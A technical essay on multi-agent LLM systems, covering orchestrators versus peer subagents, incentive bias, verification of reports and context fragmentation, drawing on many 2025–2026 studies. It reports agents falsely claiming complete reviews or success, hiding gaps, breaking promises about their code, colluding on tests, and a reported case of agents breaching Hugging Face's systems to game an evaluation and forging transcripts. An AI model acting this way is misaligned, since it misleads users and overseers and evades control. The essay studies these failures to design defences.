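Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that were small enough to fit in each model's context window. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in runs where they falsely claimed completeness, compared with 32% in runs where they opened every file.

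They then ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest. With subagents, more reviews covered every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The experiment measured what the main agent told the user, so it can't show whether the subagents misled the main agent or the main agent dropped their caveats. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

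A likely cause is that graders in training reward reports that look successful. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite OpenAI, which gave the same explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3.

### Setting λ by instruction

Unlike a division manager, a subagent needs no bonus to work hard, so the developer doesn't have to tie its goal to its own part of the work. The developer can instruct the server subagent to count a millisecond lost on the phone as heavily as a millisecond lost on the server, and give it the facts about the phone it needs for this. If the instruction works, λ is 1/2, and all structures perform equally well in the model.

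None of these experiments measured whether it works. In the cheap-talk results, asking for honesty had almost no effect while the sender's payoff stayed biased. This suggests that a developer should change the goal itself, including any score the subagent sees, rather than rely on adding a request for honesty to a selfish goal.

Agents may keep overstating their success whatever their instructions. In the file reviews, the prompt asked the agents to report how they had scoped their work. OpenAI had also trained o3 to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet three of its later GPT-5.6 models hid that their reviews were incomplete in 94% of such cases.

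### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A developer can write a rule for using reports in code, a commitment that headquarters can't make in the firm model. By the revelation principle, a general result in economics, a centre that can commit to a rule can match any other way of running the team with a rule under which every party does best by reporting honestly.

The server subagent that cares only about the server has a database that works best with 20 more entries than usual. In a peer-to-peer team, it tells the client subagent only that its figure is between 10 and 100, then sets the server's number to suit itself. A program that makes the decisions instead can produce the same result. It gets the exact figure from the server subagent, works out the client's number as if it knew only "between 10 and 100", and sets the server's number where the subagent would have set it. The server subagent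 gains nothing by lying, because the program already uses the true figure exactly as the subagent would have. A program can copy any peer-to-peer team this way or follow better rules, so central decisions are never worse in theory.

The program has the figure of 20 but must ignore it when it sets the client's number. A language model acting as orchestrator would find that hard. If its instructions are to serve the whole application, its best choice after reading the figure is to use it, and subagents that expect this have a reason to exaggerate again. A prompt that forbids using the figure is a weaker safeguard than code, because the model interprets the prompt anew each time and a persuasive report may sway it. But code covers only the choices the developer foresaw, and the principle assumes that the centre can take in everything the subagents know, which a limited context window may prevent.

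Even when a rule is binding, the choice of rule matters. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents stated their preferences among partners, and a fixed rule then paired them. Agents that misreported their preferences got partners they liked better under one rule, the Boston mechanism, but few gained by misreporting under another, EADA.

Zhou and colleagues first scored the stated confidence of each of their six agents against the truth, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. The penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, while selection is worth a fixed amount, so an agent just below the cutoff still gains by inflating its confidence. Their full rule also deducts the value of being selected and penalizes each agent for any better answer it displaces. With a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report,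 the average gap between an agent's report and its earlier private estimate was 0.014 under the full rule and 0.325 under scoring alone. A simpler rule without the displacement penalty did slightly better, at 0.007.

Both rules need an accurate figure for what being selected is worth to an agent. In simulations where that figure was off by 5%, the full rule's picks matched those from honest reports in only 46.5% of cases, and the simpler rule's picks matched in about 15%. A developer who writes the subagents' payoffs can get the figure right, but nobody can for agents with outside interests.

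### Reports that someone can check

The listener can check much of what subagents report, so those reports aren't cheap talk. If the server subagent says that converting dates adds 40 milliseconds to each request, the orchestrator can run the conversion and time it. In the model, the information loss falls to zero when the orchestrator can fully verify reports, and the orchestrator then does better than peers at any bias above 1/2, provided that the decisions need to match at all. At δ = 1 and λ = 0.6, peers do slightly better when reports are unchecked. With verified reports, the orchestrator would lose 0.400 and the peers 0.402, even if the peers could also verify each other's reports.

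Some claims remain cheap talk. No test settles whether a design will be hard to extend, or how much work is left.

A program should check the agents' work where it can. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied tasks in which the final state of a database shows whether an agent succeeded. Agents that state when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Language models that judged the same runs also tended to mistake failures for successes, because they took long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success.

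A language model can check a report well if it picks out each checkable claim and compares it with the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that works this way. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same log and simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

Checking claims doesn't catch omissions, which made up a third of the misleading file reviews. To catch them, the developer needs a list of what the subagent had to cover. Smyth and colleagues checked coverage mechanically, counting a file as opened only if a line found in no other file appeared in the output of the agent's tools.

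Checking a random sample of reports uses fewer tokens than checking them all. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, auditing one report in ten gives agents the same incentives on average as auditing every report, but makes each agent's payoff vary 15 to 30 times as much. An orchestrator that checks one report in ten will also miss most false claims, so sampling is better for finding subagents that often make them than for protecting any particular decision.

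### When subagents agree with one another and not with the user

In the firm model, the two managers' aims add up to the firm's total profit, whatever their bias, so they can't collude to both gain at the firm's expense. Subagents can collude at the user's expense. Suppose one subagent writes code, another writes the tests for it, and both score when the tests pass. They can settle on tests that the code already passes. Their interests are perfectly aligned with each other, so they tell each other the truth and coordinate well, but the user gets untested code, and better communication makes the harm worse.

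In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to game an evaluation, and some of them forged entries in their own transcripts. Logs are therefore useful as evidence only if software outside the subagents' reach writes them.

Subagents can also do harm together without sharing such an aim. Reid and colleagues describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating independently, and warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

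The remedy is to restrict which agents can talk to each other. A reviewing subagent should get the task and the finished code but no messages from the subagent that wrote it. Routing messages through an orchestrator also lets the developer read them in one place, an advantage the firm model leaves out. But an orchestrator built on the same model may share the subagents' aim, so the last check should be a person or a test that none of the agents can see or change. Payment rules are no substitute for these measures, since Zhou and colleagues state that their rule doesn't cover collusion.

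### A procedure

1. Estimate the bias. Offer the server subagent a series of changes that each save the server 10 milliseconds per request, at a stated and rising cost to the phone. A subagent that weighs both halves equally refuses once the cost passes 10. If it accepts costs up to 20, it counts its own half twice as heavily, and λ = 20/(10 + 20), or about 0.67. Put these choices inside ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and repeat them, because answers vary. If λ is well above 1/2, rewrite the goal and measure again.

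2. Make reports checkable. Ask for a number, a command or a file name behind every claim, and for a list of what the subagent left undone. Have a program compare these with the log.

3. Choose who decides. If λ is close to 1/2, the subagents' interests give no reason to prefer either structure. If a bias remains but the important reports are checkable, use an orchestrator, and put the choices you can foresee into code. If nobody can check the reports, an orchestrator is worth having only when the bias is strong and the decisions must match. With δ = 1, that means a subagent that accepts costs to the other half of about twice its own savings or more. Otherwise let the subagents decide their own parts. If they share an aim that the user doesn't, cut their direct messages whatever the value of λ.

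## Dividing the work when each agent sees only part of it

Two subagents that share a goal and report honestly can still write code that doesn't work together. Each has read different files, and each makes dozens of small choices that it never reports because it doesn't recognize them as choices. When the server subagent writes the code that returns a user's appointments, it decides whether they are sorted, which time zone they use, and whether a user with no appointments gets an empty list or nothing. The client subagent also has to decide these points, and may decide them differently. This is context fragmentation, in which the team's knowledge is split across several context windows and every agent acts on a partial view.

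Some of the resulting clashes are easy to see. If two agents change the same lines, Git, the usual program for combining changes to code, reports a conflict. Git misses other clashes. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that renames a field in an interface while another agent writes code against the old version. Git combines the two changes, and the fault appears only when the program runs.

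### Cognition's two principles

A well-known warning about this comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigns the moving background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its assignment and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like a game graphic and moves nothing like the original. The main agent then has to combine two parts that were each built on a misunderstanding.

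Copying the user's request into both assignments might fix this toy case. Yan argues that in real work, the agent has usually talked with the user at length and made several tool calls before it splits the job, and any detail from those steps may change how a subtask should be read. His first principle is therefore to share context, and to share agents' full histories instead of single messages.

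Two subagents that have both read the whole history can still produce a bird and a background in different visual styles, because neither sees what the other is doing. His second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions give bad results. More context wouldn't prevent this clash, since nobody had chosen a style when the subagents started. Someone has to choose the style beforehand, or one subagent has to wait and look at the other's work, or the two have to communicate while they work.

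Yan advised developers to rule out by default any design that breaks either principle. The simplest design that follows both is a single agent that does one thing after another. When its history outgrows the context window, a separate model can compress it into the main events and decisions, though Yan says this is hard to get right. As an example of a split that worked badly, he pointed to the many coding tools in 2024 that had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often made mistakes when the description was slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 one model more often did both.

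The Flappy Bird example is hypothetical, and the argument rests on one company's experience with its own product. But researchers could test its prediction that, in 2025, agents working together would be more fragile than one agent alone.

### One writer, with others to search, advise and review

Ten months later, Yan (2026) still objected in *Multi-Agents* to agents that write in parallel, but he now recommended a narrower kind of team in which one agent changes the shared work and the others contribute what they find or think. This single-writer rule follows from the second principle, because an agent that changes nothing can't leave a conflicting choice in the code. Subagents that only search were already common, and he considers them closer to tools than to collaborators. The reviewer and the adviser were the newer roles.

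Cognition's reviewer reads each package of changes that Devin proposes. According to Yan, it catches an average of two bugs per package, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many bugs the reviewer missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

Cognition found that the reviewer works best when it starts with a clean context, without the coding agent's history. It then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and it can question things that the coding agent accepted because the user asked for them. It also has much less text to attend to than an agent that has spent hours reading files and fixing errors, and models tend to reason less well as their context grows.

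A reviewer with a clean context is still consistent with the first principle, because the coding agent, which knows the user's instructions, decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on. If it chooses badly, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or do work that nobody asked for. Anthropic recommends a similar checker but gives it somewhat more information: the requirements and a list of the changed files. Such a checker often declares success after one or two tests pass, so Anthropic instructs it to run the complete test suite.

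An adviser, by contrast, needs the worker's whole history, because an excerpt might leave out the fact that matters. In Cognition's "smart friend" arrangement, a cheaper model does the work and can consult a stronger one, which receives that full history. The worker asks a broad question, such as what to do next. If the answer depends on a file that the worker never opened, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again. Cognition's own small model, SWE-1.5, was too weak to judge when to ask or what to ask. Pairing Claude with GPT worked better, with each consulted on what it does best. The next section covers Cognition's manager agent, which hands parts of larger jobs to other agents.

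### What a lost detail costs when everyone shares the goal

When a job is too large for one writer, the agents have to share out the decisions or pass them upwards. In the 2008 model of Alonso and colleagues, an orchestrator does as well as unbiased peers (λ = 1/2), but this result depends on complete reports. A subagent with no reason to lie may still have room to report only part of what it knows. The calculation below is ours, based on the payoffs in their model.

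In the calendar example (δ = 1, θ₁ = 20, θ₂ = 0), full information leads to decisions of 12 and 8 and a total loss of 160. If the server subagent's report is so compressed that its recipient estimates θ₁ as 5, an orchestrator sets the decisions to 3 and 2, and the total loss is 295. With peers, the client subagent makes the same mistake and picks 2, but the server subagent still has the correct θ₁ and picks 8, so the total loss is only 220.

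The message left out 15 of the 20. An unbiased peer weights its own conditions against the other's expected decision in the ratio 1 to 2δ, so it still acts on what the message left out, with a weight of 1/(1 + 2δ). Here the weight is one third, so the missing 15 moves its decision by 5, from 3 to 8. An orchestrator can't make this adjustment because it never learns what is missing.

To get the average loss, let S_C be the share of the uncertainty that remains after reports to an orchestrator, and S_D the share that remains after messages between peers. On whatever the messages do convey, both structures lose only the unavoidable A = 2δ/(1 + 4δ) per unit of uncertainty. On what the messages omit, an orchestrator loses the full amount. Peers recover a share of 1/(1 + 2δ) and lose the rest, 2δ/(1 + 2δ). The losses are therefore

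orchestrator: A(1 − S_C) + S_C

peers: A(1 − S_D) + S_D · 2δ/(1 + 2δ)

The orchestrator does better when its loss is smaller, that is, when

S_C · (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ) < S_D · 4δ²/((1 + 2δ)(1 + 4δ))

which simplifies to

S_C/S_D < (2δ/(1 + 2δ))²

| Need for coordination (δ) | Weight a peer gives to what its message left out | The orchestrator does better if S_C/S_D is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
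| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

If reports to an orchestrator and messages between peers lose the same share of information, peers always do better. At δ = 1, an orchestrator does better only if its reports lose less than half as much as the peers' messages. This is possible because an orchestrator with a nearly empty context window can read long reports and ask for more, while a peer reads its messages in the middle of its own work. When the decisions hardly need to match, the orchestrator's reports would have to be nine times as good.

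The calculation leaves out token use and errors that an orchestrator might notice by comparing two reports. It also assumes that each peer knows there is a decision to match and makes perfect use of whatever the other tells it. The first assumption fails for the Flappy Bird subagents, since neither thinks of its drawing style as something to agree on.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists have long tested whether groups pool what their members know by giving them puzzles in which the shared facts favour a wrong answer. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave such puzzles to groups of AI agents. In one, four agents choose a refuge. All of them know that one town has hotels and supplies across a bridge, that another has volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths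 to a hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Two more facts, also held by separate agents, rule out the tunnel. The hill is the right answer, but the agents can't tell until they combine these facts, and they aren't told that their information differs.

The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such puzzles. Across 15 models, groups found the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the puzzles, and they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found the same pattern in human groups, which talked more about what everybody knew than about what only one member knew.

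Li and colleagues tested whether the agents failed to share the facts or failed to combine them by forcing every agent to disclose everything in its first message. On 18 puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could reason from the facts once they had them. A separate agent that summarized the discussion after each round raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 24.1%, because it could only repeat what the others had already disclosed. The summaries raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy to 71.3%, so repetition does help some models.

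Requiring agents to share facts worked far better than asking them to. On the three hand-made puzzles, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when the prompt warned the agents that their information differed and 46.7% when it asked them to share everything, compared with 73.3% when given all the facts. On the set of 18, it reached 80.0% with a short procedure. In two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then each weighed the evidence and voted. The models date from 2025, and each puzzle contains only about a dozen facts, so agents can share everything in very little text. In a large codebase, the full information may not fit in any context window.

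### Facts that agents receive and don't use

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the doubt about which information is relevant by telling the agents what to compute and dividing the input, such as a long list of numbers, among them. Some of its 30 tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one partial result from each agent. Sorting the whole list may require every agent to hear from every other. The 1,620 runs covered teams of 2 to 100 agents, three open-weight models and three ways to communicate.

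Teams of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents did best of the three models, with 36.9% of agents ending with the right answer on average. Liu and colleagues also tested a single agent that was given the entire input. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single agent scored 97% on the simplest kind of task and 80% on the hardest, while pairs of agents scored 82% and 41%. At the largest sizes, the single agent also failed on most tasks, so the comparison there is between two methods that seldom work.

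The teams organized themselves sensibly. When they had to find a maximum, nearly all messages went to one agent, which is the most efficient pattern. The failures came later. In a sample of about 300 runs, half succeeded, and some failed for more than one reason. In 37% of runs, agents answered before they had heard from enough others, as when one agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28. In 30% of runs, agents communicated but ended with different answers, and in 29%, an agent had all the data but got the sum wrong. Answering early is partly a failure to collect information, while getting the sum wrong with all the data is purely a failure to use it.

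### Two features in one codebase

Software combines the two problems. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge their changes and run the tests for both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features.

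In the version for a 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues add that pairs of human developers solved nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. They conclude that dividing the work isn't the root cause. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when working together.

The pairs of agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines and then wrote code that didn't work together. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their parameters should take.

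Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 26%, the agents never exchanged the information they needed, for example because a direct question got no answer. In 42%, one agent had stated its plan clearly and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In the remaining 32%, an agent broke a promise about its own code, such as by reporting that it had added a check when it hadn't. So about three in four failures came after the information had been sent. This is the reverse of the pattern in HiddenBench, probably because coding partners know from the start that they have different tasks and so have something to talk about.

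The newest test uses a stronger model. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, wrote pairs of requests such as two developers might make independently. Contradictory pairs need incompatible changes to the same code, although a joint solution exists. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, for instance, while another wants an option for descending order. Complementary pairs need halves that share an interface. Claude Opus 4.8 solved these shares of 85 pairs, with costs relative to one agent that has both requests:

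| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Token cost (contradictory / complementary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| An orchestrator with both requests and a subagent for each | 58% | 77% | 1.58 / 1.18 |
| One agent after the other, on the same code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 / 1.12 |
| In parallel, with messages, each also knowing the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 / 1.31 |
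| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 / 1.43 |
| In parallel, each unaware of the other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 / 1.14 |

Letting the agents message each other helped little, but telling them each other's requests helped a lot on the contradictory pairs. Mediratta and colleagues report that agents with only a message channel usually raised the right topics, but often read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it. Putting the other agent's request in the prompt avoids the delay. The agents that knew both requests were also told to solve them together, so each may have done much of both jobs, which would explain the high cost. Working in turn cost no more than working in parallel and solved over three times as many contradictory pairs. The same gap appeared with six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, where a single hand-off did as well as one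 agent on the contradictory pairs.

### Where to split and what to send

These results favour dividing the reading among subagents before dividing the writing. Two subagents that search the same place waste tokens, but whoever reads their reports can see where they disagree, whereas two conflicting edits both end up in the program. Dividing the reading works only if each report includes the facts whose importance the subagent can't judge, such as that the calendar accepts dates only as text. HiddenBench suggests asking each subagent for a list of facts before anyone proposes an answer.

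When writing has to be split too, Anthropic advises dividing it by the context each part needs, not by the type of work. One agent should write a feature and its tests, because it already knows why the code looks as it does. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. One agent should also handle any two components that need constant back-and-forth. Where two parts must change the same code, the results for hand-offs favour doing the parts one after the other. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* likewise treats coordination as scheduling, because a warning about a clash reaches an agent after it has written the code.

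The choice between summaries and full histories depends on what the receiver will do. A summary takes up less of the receiver's context window, but its writer has to guess what the receiver will need. A full history suits an adviser, or an agent that continues the same work, but it uses more tokens with every agent that reads it and can also cause mistakes. When the second agent in Mediratta and colleagues' test could see the history of the first agent's edits, it overwrote them in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% when it saw only the current files. Judging from the logs, it often mistook the edits for failed attempts at its own task. This is a reason not to pass on a history without the request that explains it. The request the other agent was given is short, and passing it on word for word seems more useful than passing on a log of that agent's actions.

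A shared plan file gives all agents one copy of the goals, the task list and the interface. It helps with choices that someone foresaw, but agents still have to open it, see which line applies to them and follow it. For all three models in Silo-Bench, teams that communicated through shared files did worse than teams that sent direct messages.

A program can take over some of that work. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, estimated that a team of coding agents with free-form messages used 26.8% of its tokens on repeated exploration and 22.2% on repairing mismatches between modules. They then replaced the messages with a shared store. When one agent records a finding about a function, the program shows it to any other agent that opens that function. Agents also declare their interfaces, and the program rejects code that departs from a declaration. If an interface changes, agents that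 depend on it can't finish until they have read the new version.

Over five models and three sets of tasks, this team passed 28% more tests than the same team with free-form messages. It also passed 11% more than a single agent, but used 46% more tokens. In 54% of the tasks where the researchers counted, the program found a broken interface in at least one submission. With Claude Opus 4.8, the team had little or no advantage over one agent, scoring 0.68 against 0.65 on one set of tasks and 0.70 against 0.71 on another. Xue and colleagues therefore give good evidence that checked agreements work better than free-form messages, but weaker evidence that splitting the writing among agents helps at all.

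A bad split rarely shows in the subagents' own reports, since each half may be correct by itself. In 58% of the contradictory pairs that parallel agents failed, both halves had passed their own tests. In 53% of the failed complementary pairs, the code merged without a conflict, but the halves differed on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. The developer therefore needs an early test that runs both halves together, and a look at the logs for these signs:

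| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several subagents open the same files and find out the same things | The parts need the same context | Merge the parts, or attach each finding to the file it concerns |
| Both halves pass their own tests, but Git can't combine them | Both change the same code | Let one agent finish before the other starts |
| The halves merge cleanly, but the whole program fails | Unstated choices about names or formats differ | Write the interface down and have a program check it |
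| Subagents spend more tokens on messages than on work | The split follows roles such as planner and tester | Give one agent a feature together with its tests |
| The team agrees quickly, and only on facts that everyone had | Subagents left out what only they knew | Collect each subagent's facts before anyone proposes an answer |

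## Running a team through an orchestrator

In a team with an orchestrator, subagents see only what the orchestrator writes to them, and the orchestrator usually sees only what they write back. Most of the work in running such a team goes into those messages. Anthropic's research system, described in June 2025, is a well-documented example. Its lead agent splits a question among subagents that search the web, then writes an answer from their reports.

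### The steps in order

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window. The plan can be a list, but a graph is more useful for splitting work. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a common kind, in which each node is a subtask and each arrow means that one subtask needs another's result. Subtasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. In the calendar application, one subagent can read the database code while another reads the calendar's documentation, but choosing the date format has to wait for both. With an open-ended question, the first results often change what is worth searching for, so the lead agent should expect to revise the plan.

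The orchestrator then splits the job and decides how much effort to spend on each part. Models are bad at judging this. Early versions of the research system started 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic wrote rules into the lead agent's prompt. Finding a simple fact takes one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

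Next, the lead agent briefs each subagent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A better brief for the first subagent might ask which car makers cut production in 2021 and by how much, request a table with a source for every figure, point to company filings, and mention that another subagent is covering 2025. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) would add the criteria for success and when the subagent should stop and report that it is uncertain.

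The brief also has to make sense to an agent that has read nothing else. *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, includes this among its rules for orchestrators. Another of its rules is to reuse a subagent that already has the relevant context, which saves explaining everything again.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) shows how to find out why a brief failed. An orchestrator asked a coding subagent to build programs that had to use certain field names. When a finished program lacked a name, the researchers checked whether the orchestrator had never learned it, had known it but left it out of every brief, or had passed it on to a subagent that still got it wrong. A developer can do the same with any team's logs, and each cause needs a different fix.

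The subagents then work in parallel. Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five at once, and each uses three or more tools at the same time. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut the research time for complex questions by up to 90%. But in the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for the whole group to finish, so it couldn't redirect a subagent partway through, and one slow search could delay everything. Anthropic kept this design because letting the lead agent continue while the subagents worked would make it harder to combine results and contain errors.

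When a subagent finishes, it has to report enough for the orchestrator to decide what to do next. *RobotUse* (2026), which uses a main agent and subagents to control robots, asks subagents to report the outcome and the reason for it, the choices they made, what they revised, and what remains unresolved. The last two are easy to leave out of a summary. Long results such as code or tables can go into files, with only a reference in the report. This saves space in the orchestrator's context window and avoids copying the material between messages.

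The orchestrator checks and merges the reports before it decides whether to start another round of research. It can compare them with the plan to find gaps and with one another to find contradictions, but agreement between subagents is weak evidence if they used the same poor sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers, and the company added rules about source quality to the prompts. If something important is missing, the lead agent starts more subagents. Otherwise it passes the findings to a separate agent that matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

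An orchestrated team needs a rule for when to stop. Anthropic saw agents carry on after they had enough results, or search endlessly for sources that didn't exist. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that 22% of the developer-reported problems it studied concerned orchestration and execution, including systems that kept running after they should have stopped. A limit on rounds and tokens, enforced by a program, is a sensible precaution.

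### Is the gain only the extra tokens?

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, so the gain could be, for example, from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. Because the test is the company's own, its questions may also be the kind its product handles well.

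A more serious objection is that the team may have won because it used more tokens. Anthropic's teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and nearly four times as many as its single agents. The company's own analysis seems to support the objection. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

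Anthropic replies that the architecture makes it possible to use more tokens. A single agent can't use four times as many tokens to the same effect, because everything it reads accumulates in one context window, while each subagent has its own. This is a good reply when a task needs more reading than one window can hold. When it doesn't, a developer could use the extra tokens for a second attempt by the single agent, or switch to a better model. Anthropic found a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

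The 80% figure is also a correlation. An agent that gives up early uses few tokens and fails, but forcing it to continue wouldn't necessarily produce the answer. A test with equal token budgets, like Kim and colleagues', would separate the effect of the architecture from that of token use. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that most comparisons change the information agents can access along with the architecture, so they can't isolate the architecture's effect.

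An orchestrator can also reduce cost if its subagents run on a cheaper model. According to claudefa.st, a third-party site that attributes the figures to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 directing Claude Sonnet 5 workers solved 86.8% of BrowseComp problems at $18.53 each, compared with 90.8% at $40.56 without the cheaper workers. Each problem required reading about 31 million tokens, far more than a single context window can hold. The site reports the opposite result for smaller tasks. These second-hand figures fit Anthropic's argument that teams are worth using when there is too much for one agent to read.

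### When the questions are small

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators on questions that a single agent could easily handle. Each question required a few separate facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. One agent either searched for everything itself or acted as an orchestrator and sent the items to subagents running on the same model. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, an orchestrator that had to delegate did worse than the single agent in 21 and better in 10. When delegation was optional, it did worse in 22 and better in 7.

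The team did worse than the single agent even though it could search more. The single agent could make up to two searches per fact on average, while the orchestrator could call two subagents per fact, each with two searches. The extra searches therefore didn't make up for the information lost between the agents.

Most of the loss in accuracy was on facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. On older facts, forced delegation and the single agent both averaged 77% accuracy. On recent ones, the single agent scored 75% and forced delegation 66%. GPT-5 had a much larger drop on recent growth figures, from 89% alone to 35% with forced delegation.

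Recent facts are harder to delegate because the orchestrator can write mistaken guesses into the brief. One orchestrator had to find the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, and asked its subagent for a film of that name. Subagents also left failures out of their reports. One didn't mention that it couldn't open the World Bank's website, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block. When a subagent correctly reported that another book came out in 2016, the orchestrator rejected the answer because it remembered the year as 2022.

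Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report failed searches, and in another test forbade the models to repeat a query in different words. Neither instruction helped much. The orchestrators had no search tool, so they couldn't settle a disagreement by looking something up. A developer can give the orchestrator a search tool for checking doubtful reports, though this puts some of the reading back into its context window.

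### Cognition's manager agent

Cognition gave its coding agent, Devin, a similar role in March 2026. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a manager that splits a large job among child agents, each a full Devin on its own virtual machine with its own tools and tests. Unlike Anthropic's lead agent of 2025, the manager can message, pause or stop a child while it is working. It can also read a child's full log afterwards and use what it learns to split the next job better.

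The child agents write code in parallel, which seems to break Yan's single-writer rule. Cognition's suggested uses mostly avoid the problem because the pieces of work barely overlap, such as testing each page of an application separately or replacing an icon library batch by batch. When changes conflict, the manager has to resolve the conflict.

One of three problems with managers that Yan described in April 2026 is that they give overly prescriptive instructions, which he attributes to training on small delegated tasks. When the manager doesn't know the code well, a detailed instruction can send the child agent down a wrong path that it would have avoided after reading the files. Anthropic's lead agent had the opposite problem and gave too little detail. A brief can avoid both problems by specifying the result and its limits exactly and leaving the method to the agent that will read the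 code.

Managers also assume that their children know what they know. After an hour of discussion with a user, a manager may ask a child to "use the agreed format", although the child never saw the agreement. Finally, a child's discoveries don't reach its siblings. If the child working on the server finds that the database can't store time zones, it should tell the manager, which should warn the child working on the client. Models don't do this by default because, according to Yan, they haven't trained in environments where they needed to.

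Cognition has worked on each of these problems separately and is still improving its solutions, but Yan gives no figures for how often they occur now. Even so, he expects the practical kind of team to be what he calls "map-reduce-and-manage", in which a manager splits the work, child agents do it, and the manager combines the results. He considers large groups of agents that negotiate freely mostly a distraction.

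### How the orchestrator itself breaks down

When the orchestrator divides a job badly, the subagents can rarely correct it, because they don't see the whole task. Reid and colleagues therefore call the orchestrator's limitations potential bottlenecks for the whole system. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many failures start with the orchestrator. They ran four kinds of team with GPT-4o as orchestrator and sorted the failures by hand. On average, 67.7% came from the orchestrator's planning or its choice of subagent, and 32.3% from the subagents. The orchestrator's share is partly a result of its position, since it also has to deal with the subagents' mistakes, and some of those lead it to make mistakes of its own. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the exact split may not hold for newer ones.

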